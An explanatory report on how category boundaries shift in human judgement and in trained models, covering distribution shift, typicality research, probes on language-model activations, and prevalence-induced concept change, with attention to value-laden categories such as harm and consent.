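# How Learned Concept Boundaries Shift, and What That Means for Categories Such as Harm and Consent

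## Concepts, boundaries and the ways they can shift

People sort things into categories, telling birds from other animals, threats from jokes, and gifts from bribes. Trained computer models do similar work when they filter spam, flag abusive posts or refuse dangerous requests. For both people and models, a category boundary is the line between the cases they count as members of a category and the cases they don't. The line may be sharp or gradual, and it can move with the mix of recent cases or the context of a judgement. Sometimes the world changes instead, and a line that used to be in the right place no longer is. Both kinds of change matter a lot for categories such as harm and consent, where the judgement decides what someone may do or what happens to them.

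Suppose a judge starts making more mistakes. The cases may have changed, the judge's boundary may have moved, or the right boundary may have changed while the judge's stayed the same. These explanations are easy to confuse because each can produce the same drop in accuracy.

### Concepts and borderline cases

Philosophers still argue about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes the default view in cognitive science, that a concept is a mental representation, a kind of inner symbol, and a rival view that it is an ability. Having the concept of a cat, on the rival view, might mean being able to tell cats from non-cats and draw certain inferences about cats. The ability is more useful for studying where a concept's boundaries fall, because experimenters can observe it in both people and machines. In this report, a person or model has a concept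 if they have a fairly stable rule or disposition for sorting cases, whether it rests on a symbol, remembered examples or numerical weights.

An old and attractive theory holds that each concept has a definition. A bachelor is an unmarried man, and anything that meets both conditions is in. If all concepts worked like this, boundaries would come free with the definitions. Many everyday words don't cooperate. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, cites a well-known finding about the word "vehicle": everyone agrees that a car is one, but people disagree with each other about elevators, and the same person may answer differently on different occasions. The car is a clear member, a banana would be a clear non-member, and the elevator is a borderline case, meaning a doubtful one that attracts competing verdicts. (Even clear members differ in typicality, that is, in how good an example of the category people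 judge them to be.)

A boundary with borderline cases is gradual and can be drawn as a curve. Égré uses the example of "tall". With a sharp boundary at 180 cm, the curve is a step, and only people above that height count as tall. If the cut-off instead varies between speakers or occasions, in a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the step becomes an S-shaped curve. A man of 175 cm then counts as tall about 16% of the time, a man of 180 cm half the time, and a man of 185 cm about 84% of the time. Some of the disagreement behind such curves is permissible. A 16-year-old and a 50-year-old put the start of old age at different points, and neither is misusing the word. When a word draws on several features, people can also disagree about which features count and how heavily. "Harm" is surely one of these words, since it can involve injury, lost money and distress.

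Some verdicts are still better than others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes what a thinker sorts under a concept from what the concept correctly refers to. Someone who thinks that arthritis can occur in a muscle has a concept of arthritis but applies it wrongly. The boundary a judge draws can therefore differ from the correct one, which for a vague word may be a band rather than a sharp line.

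### How a model acquires a boundary

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to categories. Its developers start with examples that people have labelled, say ten thousand messages marked harmful or harmless, and training gradually adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce a penalty for wrong answers. The finished classifier turns the features of a new message into a score. Someone then has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which a message counts as harmful. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones, so, as Égré points out, the choice depends partly on how much each outcome matters. The classifier is never given the rule the labellers followed. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier has to infer the policy behind the labels from what the unsafe examples have in common and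 how they differ from the safe ones.

A large language model acquires its categories less directly. Developers train it to produce text, and the statistics of which words occur together carry a lot of information about meaning. Later training on examples of good and bad answers shapes how it responds to, for instance, a request for help with a crime. The resulting model can sort cases on request, without a special classifier. It can also apply a written policy supplied with the message, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models do. This makes the boundary much easier to revise, although OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still sort content more accurately.

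Researchers can also look for a category inside the model. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it turns input into output. At a given layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, they form a list of 4,096 numbers. A probe is a simple classifier trained on such lists to detect whether a concept is present. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used pairs of prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" (a programmer's question about a stuck program) and "How can I kill a person?". To compute its score, *w · x + b*, his probe multiplies each activation in the list *x* by a learned weight from *w*, adds up the products, and adds a constant *b*. The probe's boundary is the set of points where the score is zero. Probes started out as a diagnostic technique, according to *Building Production-Ready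 Probes For Gemini* (2026), and researchers have since adapted them into safety monitors. However, a probe's boundary may not match the one the language model follows when it answers.

### Changes in the cases, the labels and the judge

Machine-learning researchers use "distribution shift" for any difference between a model's training cases and the cases it later has to handle. They distinguish its types using some notation. Let *x* be a case as the judge receives it, here the text of a message, and let *y* be the right label, harmful or harmless. *P(x)* is how common each sort of message is, *P(y)* is the share of messages that are harmful, and *P(y|x)* is the probability that a message is harmful given its text. The names for these shifts are inconsistent. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardise them in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, but in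 *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) still listed seven alternative names for one of the shifts. The definitions below follow theirs in substance.

In covariate shift, *P(x)* changes while *P(y|x)* stays the same. For example, after Twitter doubled its maximum message length to 280 characters in 2017, a detector of abusive tweets would have had to classify longer texts, but the correct label for any particular text did not change.

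In prevalence shift, *P(y)* changes: harmful messages become rarer or more common, while each kind goes on looking the way it did. The book *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on a collection that was half spam and then used on real mail, where the share is 10%. A threat detector can run into the same thing. The book adds that *P(y|x)* does not change here, and that is where González and colleagues are the better guide, because in general it does. Say the phrase "you're finished" occurs in 20% of threats and 2% of harmless messages. By Bayes' rule, when half of all messages are threats, the probability that a message with this phrase is a threat is

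0.20 × 0.5 / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) ≈ 0.91.

When only a tenth of messages are threats, it is

0.20 × 0.1 / (0.20 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53.

Nobody has redefined "threat" in between, but the phrase is only part of each message, and it has become weaker evidence about the rest.

In concept shift, the right label for a given case changes. For example, a platform might decide that posting a stranger's home address now counts as harmful. The boundary of harm has moved, so a post that was acceptable yesterday would be labelled harmful today, and *P(y|x)* has changed. González and colleagues regard this as the hardest shift for any system that learns from examples, plausibly because the old examples now have the wrong labels. Concept shift can also happen without a rule change, when features that used to occur together no longer do. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) call this model splintering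 in *Concept Extrapolation*.

*P(y|x)* can change under both prevalence shift and concept shift, so a change in it doesn't show which one has occurred. A better test is to take one message, with every relevant fact about it specified, and ask whether its correct label has changed.

All three shifts concern the cases and their right labels. Boundary drift is a change in the judge, whose verdict *f(x)* on whether case *x* is a member changes for some cases that have themselves stayed the same. Researchers can detect it by presenting old cases to the judge again and comparing the verdicts. A detector whose weights, threshold and other inputs all stay fixed cannot drift, however the messages change. A human moderator can drift, as can a detector whose developers retrain it or adjust its threshold.

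### The same drop in accuracy from three causes

Imagine a harm detector that is right on 98% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones. If *b* is the share of borderline cases, its overall accuracy is

0.98 × (1 − *b*) + 0.60 × *b*.

The detector's overall accuracy is 96.1% when 5% of messages are borderline and 82.8% when 40% are. In a batch of a thousand messages, that is a rise from 39 errors to 172. The detector's boundary has not moved, so it classifies any given message as it would have before. It makes more errors because many more of the messages are borderline, and it was always bad at those. This kind of change in the mix of inputs is called covariate shift.

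Two other changes could also have lowered accuracy to 82.8%. With boundary drift, borderline cases stay at 5%, but a careless retraining leaves the detector right on only 84% of clear cases. With concept shift, the messages and the detector stay the same, but the platform rewrites its policy, which reverses the right label for 133 of every thousand messages, all of which the detector used to get right. In both cases, errors rise from 39 to 172 per thousand. An operator who sees only the accuracy figure can't tell these situations apart. Rerunning the detector on a stored set of old messages would reveal the drift, and having people relabel that set under the current policy would reveal the concept shift.

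Real evaluations have a similar structure. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) compared image classifiers on the original test set of a standard benchmark and on a newly collected one. To illustrate how a small change in the mix of easy and hard images could produce the pattern of scores, the paper used a model in which the error rate on hard images is κ times the rate on easy ones. (In the example above, κ is 20, since 40% is twenty times 2%.) It does not claim that this is the true explanation. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) built a method for dividing a loss of accuracy into three parts: one from a greater share of hard but familiar cases, one from a changed relation between features and outcomes, and one from cases that were rare or absent in training.

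The effect can be drastic in harm detectors. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) fitted probes to tell harmful requests from ordinary harmless instructions, and set each threshold so that about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests would score above it. He then applied the unchanged probes to 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. The probe on a version of Llama 3.1 8B blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. Its boundary had not moved, but these requests lay much closer to the harmful ones than the ordinary instructions had.

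### Value-laden categories

The worked example relied on the assumption that every borderline message has a right answer. Without it, "60% right" would have no meaning. This assumption is mostly safe with birds. If someone mistakes a bat for a bird, a zoologist can explain why they are wrong. With harm, people may disagree about what the right answer is.

A value-laden category both describes and evaluates the cases it is applied to. Philosophers call the corresponding concepts "thick", a label that goes back to Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), and contrast them with "thin" ones such as good, bad and wrong. *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Pekka Väyrynen's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with "selfish". Calling an act selfish means judging it bad in some way, but the person must also have put themselves ahead of others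 to a significant degree. Williams described such concepts as both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether they apply depends on the facts, and when they do apply, that often gives someone a reason to act. Harm and consent fit this description well enough. Saying that a patient consented to an operation reports something about what the patient understood and agreed to, and also bears on whether the surgeon did wrong.

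Mistakes about these categories differ from mistakes about birds partly because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the label. Väyrynen's example is "lewd". Two people may agree that something was an overt sexual display, but one of them may refuse to call it lewd because she rejects the sexual morality behind the word. Online platforms similarly disagree about what counts as harm, and OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard so that each developer can supply its own policy. Moving a detector from one platform to another can therefore cause concept shift, even if no time has passed. The detector's measured accuracy also depends on who labelled the data. If labellers split 60 to 40 over a message, a detector that matches the majority is scored as right, but the same verdict could be scored as wrong with a different panel.

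The label also determines how someone is treated. This is not unique to value-laden categories. A wrong diagnosis of pneumonia can seriously harm a patient, but further tests can usually show whether the patient had it. In moderation, labels affect people and are also hard to verify. Schwarz describes a security analyst who examines a malicious program during an authorised investigation, and an attacker who adapts the same program to deploy it. Their requests may share most of their vocabulary but call for opposite decisions, and the authorisation that separates them may be missing from the text. A threshold low enough to stop the attacker may also block the analyst. Whoever sets the threshold must also make a value judgement about how many analysts it is acceptable to turn away for each attacker stopped.

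## Typical and atypical members, in people and in language models

Psychologists learned much of what they know about category boundaries by studying birds, furniture and sports, which are less contested categories than harm. Even with these categories, people disagree about doubtful cases and change their own answers from month to month. Language models show some of the same structure, but how much researchers find depends heavily on their methods.

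### Good and poor examples

In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Eleanor Rosch (1975) gave 209 students lists of 50 to 60 items under each of ten category names, including fruit, bird, vehicle and weapon. The students rated how well each item fit their idea of the category, from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). Rosch explained in the instructions that "some reds are redder than others", and that to her a retriever was a very doggy dog and a Pekinese a less doggy one. She also told the students that their ratings should not depend on how much they liked an item, since someone can prefer to own a Pekinese without thinking it the best example of a dog.

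The average ratings were very stable. When Rosch split the students into two random halves, the halves' averages correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the top item a 1. In an earlier study, from 1973, Rosch used six items from each of eight categories and found that typicality ratings also predicted how quickly people could verify sentences such as "A robin is a bird".

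Shared attributes partly explain why some members of a category are more typical than others. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, had people list the attributes of items and found that the most typical members share the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with other categories. A robin flies, sings and perches like many other birds, whereas a penguin does none of these and swims after fish like a seal.

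A correlation of 0.97 between group averages still leaves a lot of room for individuals to differ, because averaging cancels out most personal quirks. Each half of Rosch's sample had about 104 students. If the correlation between any two of them were only 0.24, the standard formula for the reliability of an average (the Spearman–Brown formula) would give

104 × 0.24 / (1 + 103 × 0.24) ≈ 0.97.

So Rosch's figures are compatible with Lawrence Barsalou's reports in the 1980s that typicality orderings are unstable. Different people order the same items differently, and one person's ordering can change between sessions or when an experimenter asks them to take someone else's point of view. *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) cites this work as part of the evidence that people don't retrieve quite the same information about a category each time they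 think about it.

### Doubtful members and changed answers

Rosch asked people how good an example of a category something was, while McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked whether it was a member at all. Thirty students gave yes-or-no answers to 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, and repeated the task about a month later. A separate group rated typicality. Everyone said both times that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. The students disagreed with one another about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers. Overall, 17% of answers went against the majority and 12% changed between sessions. Verheyen and colleagues report that a 2006 replication found 19% and 10%.

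These numbers provide a baseline for detecting boundary drift by showing a judge old cases again. On lists like these, with many doubtful items, people change about one answer in ten when nobody has tried to influence them. It would therefore be normal for a moderator to reverse 12% of last month's verdicts on a similarly mixed set of messages. Stronger evidence of drift would be if nearly all the reversals went in one direction, such as from harmless to harmful.

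When someone changes their answer about whether an item belongs to a category, psychologists have usually assumed that the person still applies the same criterion but has changed their threshold, which is how much evidence they want that the item meets it. Verheyen and colleagues suspected that the criterion itself sometimes changes. In their example, someone who thinks a sport must be competitive and game-like may accept chess and reject hiking, while someone who thinks it must involve physical effort will reject chess and may accept hiking. Two people who both go by effort can still disagree about whether hiking takes enough of it, because their thresholds differ.

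To separate changes in threshold from changes in criterion, the researchers asked 60 students about 132 items in six categories, twice, a month apart. Three were ordinary categories (fish, sports and tools), and three were made up for a purpose, such as things you would rescue from a burning house. The students changed 16% of their answers in the ordinary categories and 19% in the others. Only eight items, all clear members such as goldfish, tennis and hammer, got the same answer from every student in both sessions. A person who lowers their threshold accepts more items in roughly the same order, while a new criterion changes the order. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that assigned each student, in each session, to one of two groups according to which items they accepted relative to others. By this test, 73% of the students switched criterion in at least one category.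 The figure would probably be lower for categories in general, because the researchers deliberately picked categories in which earlier work had found two criteria in use.

The same ambiguity arises when a moderator starts flagging more messages as harmful. They may now need less evidence of injury, or they may have begun to count humiliation as harm too. Either change would increase the number of flags, but the kinds of message they newly flag might show which one occurred.

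### Contents and ideals

Context can shift a boundary more predictably. In the early 1970s the linguist William Labov asked people to name drawings of vessels. His curves, reproduced in the Université Sorbonne Nouvelle course handout *Sémantique distributionnelle*, show people moving gradually from "cup" to "bowl" as the vessels get wider relative to their depth. When people imagine food inside, they switch to "bowl" at smaller widths.

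Whether the boundary moved in this experiment depends on what counts as the case. If the case is only the drawing, people judged the same case differently. If it also includes the imagined contents, they may have applied one rule throughout, based on both width and contents. Anyone who tests a judge for drift has to make the same choice, because a message shown again without its surrounding conversation may no longer be the same case.

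Barsalou also found that in some categories, the most typical member is the one closest to an ideal, which may be very different from the average member. For example, the ideal food to eat on a diet has no calories, so celery is a better example than a sandwich, even if most dieters eat more sandwiches. Ideals plausibly also affect typicality in value-laden categories, where people have views about how things should be.

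### Prototypes and stored examples

Psychologists have tried to explain these findings with two families of models. In a prototype model, a person keeps a summary of each category. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) describes a version with three parts. The first is the prototype, a set of attributes that describe the average or ideal member, some weighted more than others. The second is the new item's similarity to the prototype, which depends on those weights. The third is a threshold, and the person answers yes if the similarity is above it. Small variations in the threshold produce an S-shaped curve, as they did for "tall".

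The attributes need not be visible. Hampton stresses that parentage, function and internal organs can all count towards similarity, so the theory need not classify a silk flower as a flower just because it looks like one.

In an exemplar model, there is no summary. The person stores individual cases and compares the new item with all of them. In the version that Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s, the similarity between two cases is exp(−*c* · *d*), where *d* is the distance between them and *c* sets how fast similarity fades with distance. Identical cases have a similarity of 1. Leaving out refinements such as different weights for different features, the probability of putting an item *x* in category A is

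*P*(A | *x*) = (sum of the similarities of *x* to the stored A cases) / (sum of its similarities to all stored cases).

The models usually classify typical items the same way, since these lie close both to the prototype and to many stored cases. They can classify an atypical item differently. Suppose a child knows only how aquatic various animals are, on a scale from 0 to 10. She has stored four birds (a robin, a sparrow and a pigeon at 0, and an emperor penguin at 8) and four sea mammals (an otter, a seal and a walrus at 6, and a dolphin at 10). Now she meets a king penguin, which is also at 8.

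On a simple prototype model, she compares the king penguin with the average bird and the average sea mammal. The average bird is at 2, which is 6 away, and the average sea mammal is at 7, which is 1 away, so she calls the king penguin a sea mammal.

On the exemplar model with *c* = 1, its similarity to the emperor penguin is exp(0) = 1, and its similarity to each of the other three birds is exp(−8), or about 0.0003. The total for birds is 1.001. All four sea mammals are 2 away, so each contributes exp(−2), or about 0.135, for a total of 0.541. The probability that she calls it a bird is

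1.001 / (1.001 + 0.541) ≈ 0.65.

The one remembered penguin outweighs the four mammals. Without it, the probability would be about 0.002. At *c* = 0.5, more distant cases count for more, so the probability falls to 0.42 and the child leans towards sea mammal. Richer features would let the prototype model classify the penguin correctly, since penguins have beaks and feathers, but the models would still differ. If people judge by stored cases, a few unusual examples can help them classify similar cases correctly, even far from the category's centre, and a change in the cases they have recently met can move the boundary.

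Neither model explains all the evidence. Hampton describes experiments by Lance Rips and Allan Collins in which a group might consist of, for example, ten-year-olds and their fathers, so hardly anyone was average height. People rated someone of average height as more typical of the group than someone of a common height, but less likely to belong to it. An exemplar model predicts the second judgement but not the first. Apparently people can use either an average or the actual spread of cases, depending on the question.

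### Why typicality is not membership

A penguin is a poor example of a bird, but it is fully a bird. Critics of prototype theory have made this point since the early 1980s, because it suggests that typicality ratings measure something other than membership. Grandmothers are perhaps the clearest case. White hair and a rocking chair make a woman a more typical grandmother, but she only has to be a parent's mother to be one. Rosch's scale didn't separate typicality from membership, since a 7 could mean a very poor example or "not a member at all".

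Hampton concedes that typicality and membership can differ for categories with explicit definitions, such as grandmothers and prime numbers. For everyday categories without such definitions, he asked whether people more often accept an item as a member when it is rated as more typical. McCloskey and Glucksberg had published typicality ratings and membership judgments from separate groups of people, and he analysed 482 of their items in 17 categories. After he corrected for differences between the category lists, typicality accounted for about 86% of the variation in how often people accepted an item as a member. Clear members and clear non-members make a strong relationship easier to find, so he also looked at the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people had accepted. For these items, the correlation between predicted and actual acceptance was still 0.85.

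Thirty-six items, about 7.5% of the total, fell well off the curve. People rated whales, porpoises and seals as more typical of fish than their acceptance rates would suggest, presumably because they look like fish. They accepted tomatoes and olives as fruits more often than the typicality ratings predicted. Orange juice got a high typicality rating as a fruit because people associate it with fruit, although it is a fruit product. Lampreys got a lower typicality rating as fish than their acceptance rate would suggest, because people tend to rate an animal they don't know well as untypical, even if they know that it is a fish.

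Rips had argued that similarity and membership can diverge more radically. He told people about a bird-like creature that turned into something like an insect after exposure to hazardous chemicals. They judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. Hampton finds faults in the study's design but accepts that strange cases like this one may break the usual link. He also reports evidence that appearance can outweigh origin. When people heard about a fruit from an orange tree that looked and tasted like a lemon because of its growing conditions, only a third of them said it was really an orange.

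Typicality therefore predicts well where people will doubt membership, but it is unreliable for particular items. A politely worded threat may be atypical, but it can be as much a threat as a shouted one. A harm detector that has learned only what threats are usually like could easily miss it.

### Typicality inside language models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) uses the old rating studies to test language models. The researchers digitised the data from Rosch's two studies and from McCloskey and Glucksberg, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with embeddings from more than 40 models. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word. They used both the fixed embedding a word has before the model processes any context and the activations at each later layer, usually for a short sentence such as "This is a robin."

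They wanted to know, to begin with, whether the embeddings fall into the same groups that people use. For this they ran k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies near the centre of its cluster, and set the number to match the human categories. They scored the result by adjusted mutual information. Mutual information, *I*, is how much an item's cluster reduces one's uncertainty about its human category. Even random clusters share some information with the human ones, so the adjusted score subtracts the amount expected by chance:

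AMI = (*I* − *I*chance) / (*I*max − *I*chance).

A score of 0 means the groupings match no better than chance, and 1 means they are identical. The models averaged about 0.45 on fixed embeddings and 0.55 at their best layer. Both are well above chance, although 0.55 does not mean that 55% of the items ended up in the right group. The 0.55 is also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose each model's best layer using the same score they reported. An appendix table with separate results for each dataset gives much lower figures for the fixed embeddings, which are hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45. In that table, BERT-large, an encoder (a model built to represent text rather than generate it), scores between 0.16 and 0.27, and several Llama models score below 0.1.

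To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name. "Robin", for example, should lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitudes. They then compared the results with human ratings using a Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the items. Most correlations were below 0.2, which is weak. If people ranked five birds from most to least typical as robin, sparrow, eagle, ostrich, penguin, a model that ranked them sparrow, penguin, robin, eagle, ostrich would have a correlation of exactly 0.2.

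Bigger models did no better. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored between 0.12 and 0.16 on the three datasets, while Word2Vec, a simple system from 2013 that only produces embeddings, scored between 0.35 and 0.44. The layers that grouped items best also tended to preserve typicality worse than the fixed embeddings did.

Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. As support, they show that the models' clusters strike a better balance than human categories between using few groups and keeping each one tight. This is weak support, because k-means is designed to make clusters tight in a model's own embedding space, and the human categories were never fitted to that space. The human categories would probably score worse on this measure whatever people's concepts were like.

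The typicality result has limits too. The researchers needed access to embeddings, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, and their largest model had 72 billion parameters. The items were isolated words or words in a minimal sentence. It's also not entirely clear what the correlations compare, because the main text describes the distance to the category name and the table captions describe the distance to the cluster's centre. Above all, cosine similarity captures only one way a model might store typicality. A model could store it in a form that this measure misses and still use it to answer a question. Something like this probably happens. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Tom Heyman and Geert Heyman in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64.

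### Concepts in context

Models' concepts look much more human-like when they are measured using descriptions instead of single words. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted models with examples of descriptions paired with the right word, followed by a new description to name, such as "Earth's natural satellite". Llama 3 70B produced exactly the right word about 80% of the time with one example and about 89% with 24. The researchers then used the activations the model had formed from each description as its representation of the concept.

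When the researchers used these representations to assign each object to the category with the nearest prototype, the results matched human labels for 91% of objects, compared with 78% for the older FastText word embeddings. An exemplar method was about as accurate, so the result doesn't favour either theory. The researchers also used the representations to predict how people rate things on particular features, such as the speed of animals. Over 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82, although predictions for the age of clothing were poor. When people picked the odd one out of three pictured objects, the representations predicted 52% of their choices. Guessing would predict 33%, and the researchers estimated that the best achievable score was 68%, given how much people disagree. The model did worst when people had relied on colour or texture,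 perhaps because it was trained only on text.

Shani and colleagues also tested Llama 3 70B and found typicality correlations of about 0.15 using fixed embeddings. The contrast with 0.82 is partly due to context, since a description and a few examples make the intended sense of a word much clearer. The tasks also differ, because Xu and colleagues asked questions like how fast a cheetah is, rather than how good an example of an animal it is. Their work shows that the model contains graded, human-like information about concepts, but it doesn't establish whether the model's sense of typicality matches people's.

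Pedrotti and colleagues came closer to that question, with less encouraging results. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, glasses and fir trees, and treated the kinds that came to mind most readily as the most typical. When eight open models did the same task, at most about a quarter of their top answers matched people's. Some mismatches were harmless. For dogs, one model listed the beagle and the husky where people had the dachshund and the chihuahua. Other answers were made up, such as a "red California fir", seemingly by copying the form of real names. The low overlap therefore reflects both a different ordering of real examples and mistakes about what exists. Some mismatch would also appear between two groups of Italians.

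They also tested typicality without asking the models to write anything. For each category, they took the examples that people named most and least readily and put each into a sentence of the form "X is a type of glass". A model got the pair right if it assigned a higher probability to the sentence with the more typical example. Guessing would give 50%. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 59% when the two examples were close in how readily people named them and 70% when they were far apart. So the models had some sensitivity to typicality, and it was greater where people's preferences were stronger. The models had learned mostly from languages other than Italian, which may have lowered their accuracy.

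To have human-like boundaries, a model must match how much people disagree as well as their average answer. People disagree about doubtful items, and the extent of their disagreement is one measure of graded membership. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, studied this kind of variation in word associations, where people give the first word that a cue brings to mind. They gave each of 490 cues to three open models a hundred times. For "beach", 47% of people said "sand", and people gave 30 different answers. At a standard setting for randomness, Mistral 7B gave "sand" 49% of the time and produced 17 different answers. Qwen 2.5 32B, the largest of the three, gave "sand" every time.

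More generally, the larger model's answers resembled those of one very typical person asked a hundred times. The task tested word association, not categorisation, but a model that judged doubtful items in this way would turn a gradual human boundary into a sharp one. If 60% of people would call a message harmful, such a model would classify it as harmful on every run, and repeating the question would not reveal that the other 40% disagreed.

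## How boundaries move when one kind of case becomes rare

People's answers about doubtful cases vary even when nobody tries to influence them, but experimenters can also shift those answers in a particular direction by changing how often each kind of case appears. When clear members of a category become rare, people tend to widen the category to include cases they used to reject, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. A classifier designed to minimize errors should narrow the category instead, and under some conditions people do too.

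### Dots, faces and research proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments with a total of 342 Harvard students. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, each for half a second, and pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". The dots ranged in small steps from very purple to very blue. For about half of the students, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the others, that share stayed at 50% for the first 200 trials, then fell in stages to 6% by trial 351 and remained there.

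The students who saw a stable mix of dots answered in much the same way at the end as at the start. Those who saw fewer and fewer blue dots began to call dots from the middle of the range blue, although they had earlier called the same colours not blue. This change in judgment is boundary drift.

The other experiments varied the procedure or the category:

| What changed | People | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
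| Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | 21 | 12.5 |
| The same, with a warning that blue dots would become rarer | 39 | 21.7 |
| The same, with no instruction / an instruction to be consistent / the instruction and a bonus | 91 | 22.0 / 27.8 / 15.3 |
| Blue dots fell gradually / abruptly | 37 | 15.9 / 15.3 |
| Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | 22 | −8.1 |
| Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | 48 | 4.8 |
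| Unethical research proposals fell from 33% to 4% | 84 | 5.1 |

The coefficient comes from a statistical model of the students' answers. It measures how much the two groups differed in the way the link between a case's position on the scale and the answer changed over the trials. All the coefficients were statistically significant, but they don't show how far the boundary moved. If a boundary only slid along the scale, most of the change would appear in other terms of the model, because this coefficient mainly reflects changes in the steepness of the curve. The plotted curves are better evidence of a slide, since they separate in the middle of the range and meet at the ends.

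Telling students to give the same answer if they saw a dot again did not reduce the effect. Adding a $10 bonus for the five most consistent people reduced it, but not to zero. The bonus was small, and the students had no record of their earlier answers, so they would have had to remember exact shades of purple for about half an hour. The result shows that trying to be consistent is not enough, but it leaves open whether better tools would help.

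The last experiment comes closest to testing a value-laden category. Students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for research on human volunteers. In one proposal that outside raters had found ambiguous, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

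Levari and colleagues think the boundaries of some concepts should move. A shopper can reasonably accept speckled bananas as ripe when few yellow ones are left, but a police officer shouldn't start counting jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. They also point out that "Is this dot blue?" has no objectively correct answer, so the experiments show that the boundary moved, but not that it ended up in the wrong place. For an ethics board, the movement is troubling even if either verdict on a borderline proposal is defensible, because a researcher's approval then depends on which other proposals the board was reviewing.

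### Range, rank and recent answers

The best-known explanation is much older than the experiments. In Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from 1965, people judge a case by comparing it with the others they have met. They consider how far it lies between the lowest and the highest case, which gives a range value *R*, and how many cases rank below it, which gives a frequency value *F*. The judgement *J* is a weighted average of the two:

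*J* = *w* · *R* + (1 − *w*) · *F*.

For a case with value *s*, *R* = (*s* − lowest) / (highest − lowest). If the case ranks *r*th from the bottom among *N* cases, *F* = (*r* − 1) / (*N* − 1). Experiments suggest that *w* is about 0.5.

Say each dot has a blueness score from 0 to 100, and someone calls it blue when *J* is above 0.5. While the scores are evenly spread, a dot at 45 has *R* = 0.45 and *F* = 0.45, so the answer is "not blue". Now let 94% of the dots come from the lower half. *R* is still 0.45, because a few very blue dots still turn up. But about 85% of dots now rank below this one (0.94 × 45/50), so

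*J* = 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.65,

and the answer becomes "blue". The boundary itself falls from 50 to about 35.

The theory also suggests that stretching the scale can counteract the shift. If the few remaining blue dots are so blue that the scale extends to 200, the dot at 45 has an *R* of only 0.225, and *J* drops to 0.54. David Levari tried this kind of change in 2022. According to Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), stretching the range of the rare category reduced or eliminated the effect. Judgements about salaries also support the theory. In *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, researchers varied what other people in the same job earned and asked how satisfied people would be with a given salary. The results contradicted four of six theories but fitted range-frequency theory and a similar theory that uses rank alone. The rank-only theory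 could not explain what happened when the researchers changed the highest and lowest salaries.

A rival account holds that each judgement depends partly on the last few cases and answers, with no need for a sense of the whole range. A dot between blue and purple looks bluer after a run of purple ones, while the habit of repeating answers has the opposite effect. Both effects occur even when the mix of colours is stable, but then they don't produce a trend. Once most dots are purple, the contrast consistently makes ambiguous dots look bluer. The results in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* fit this account fairly well. Older people shifted less than younger ones in both colour and ethical judgements. In a computational model, their tendency to repeat answers explained part of the difference, since repeating an answer when most dots are purple usually means saying "not blue".

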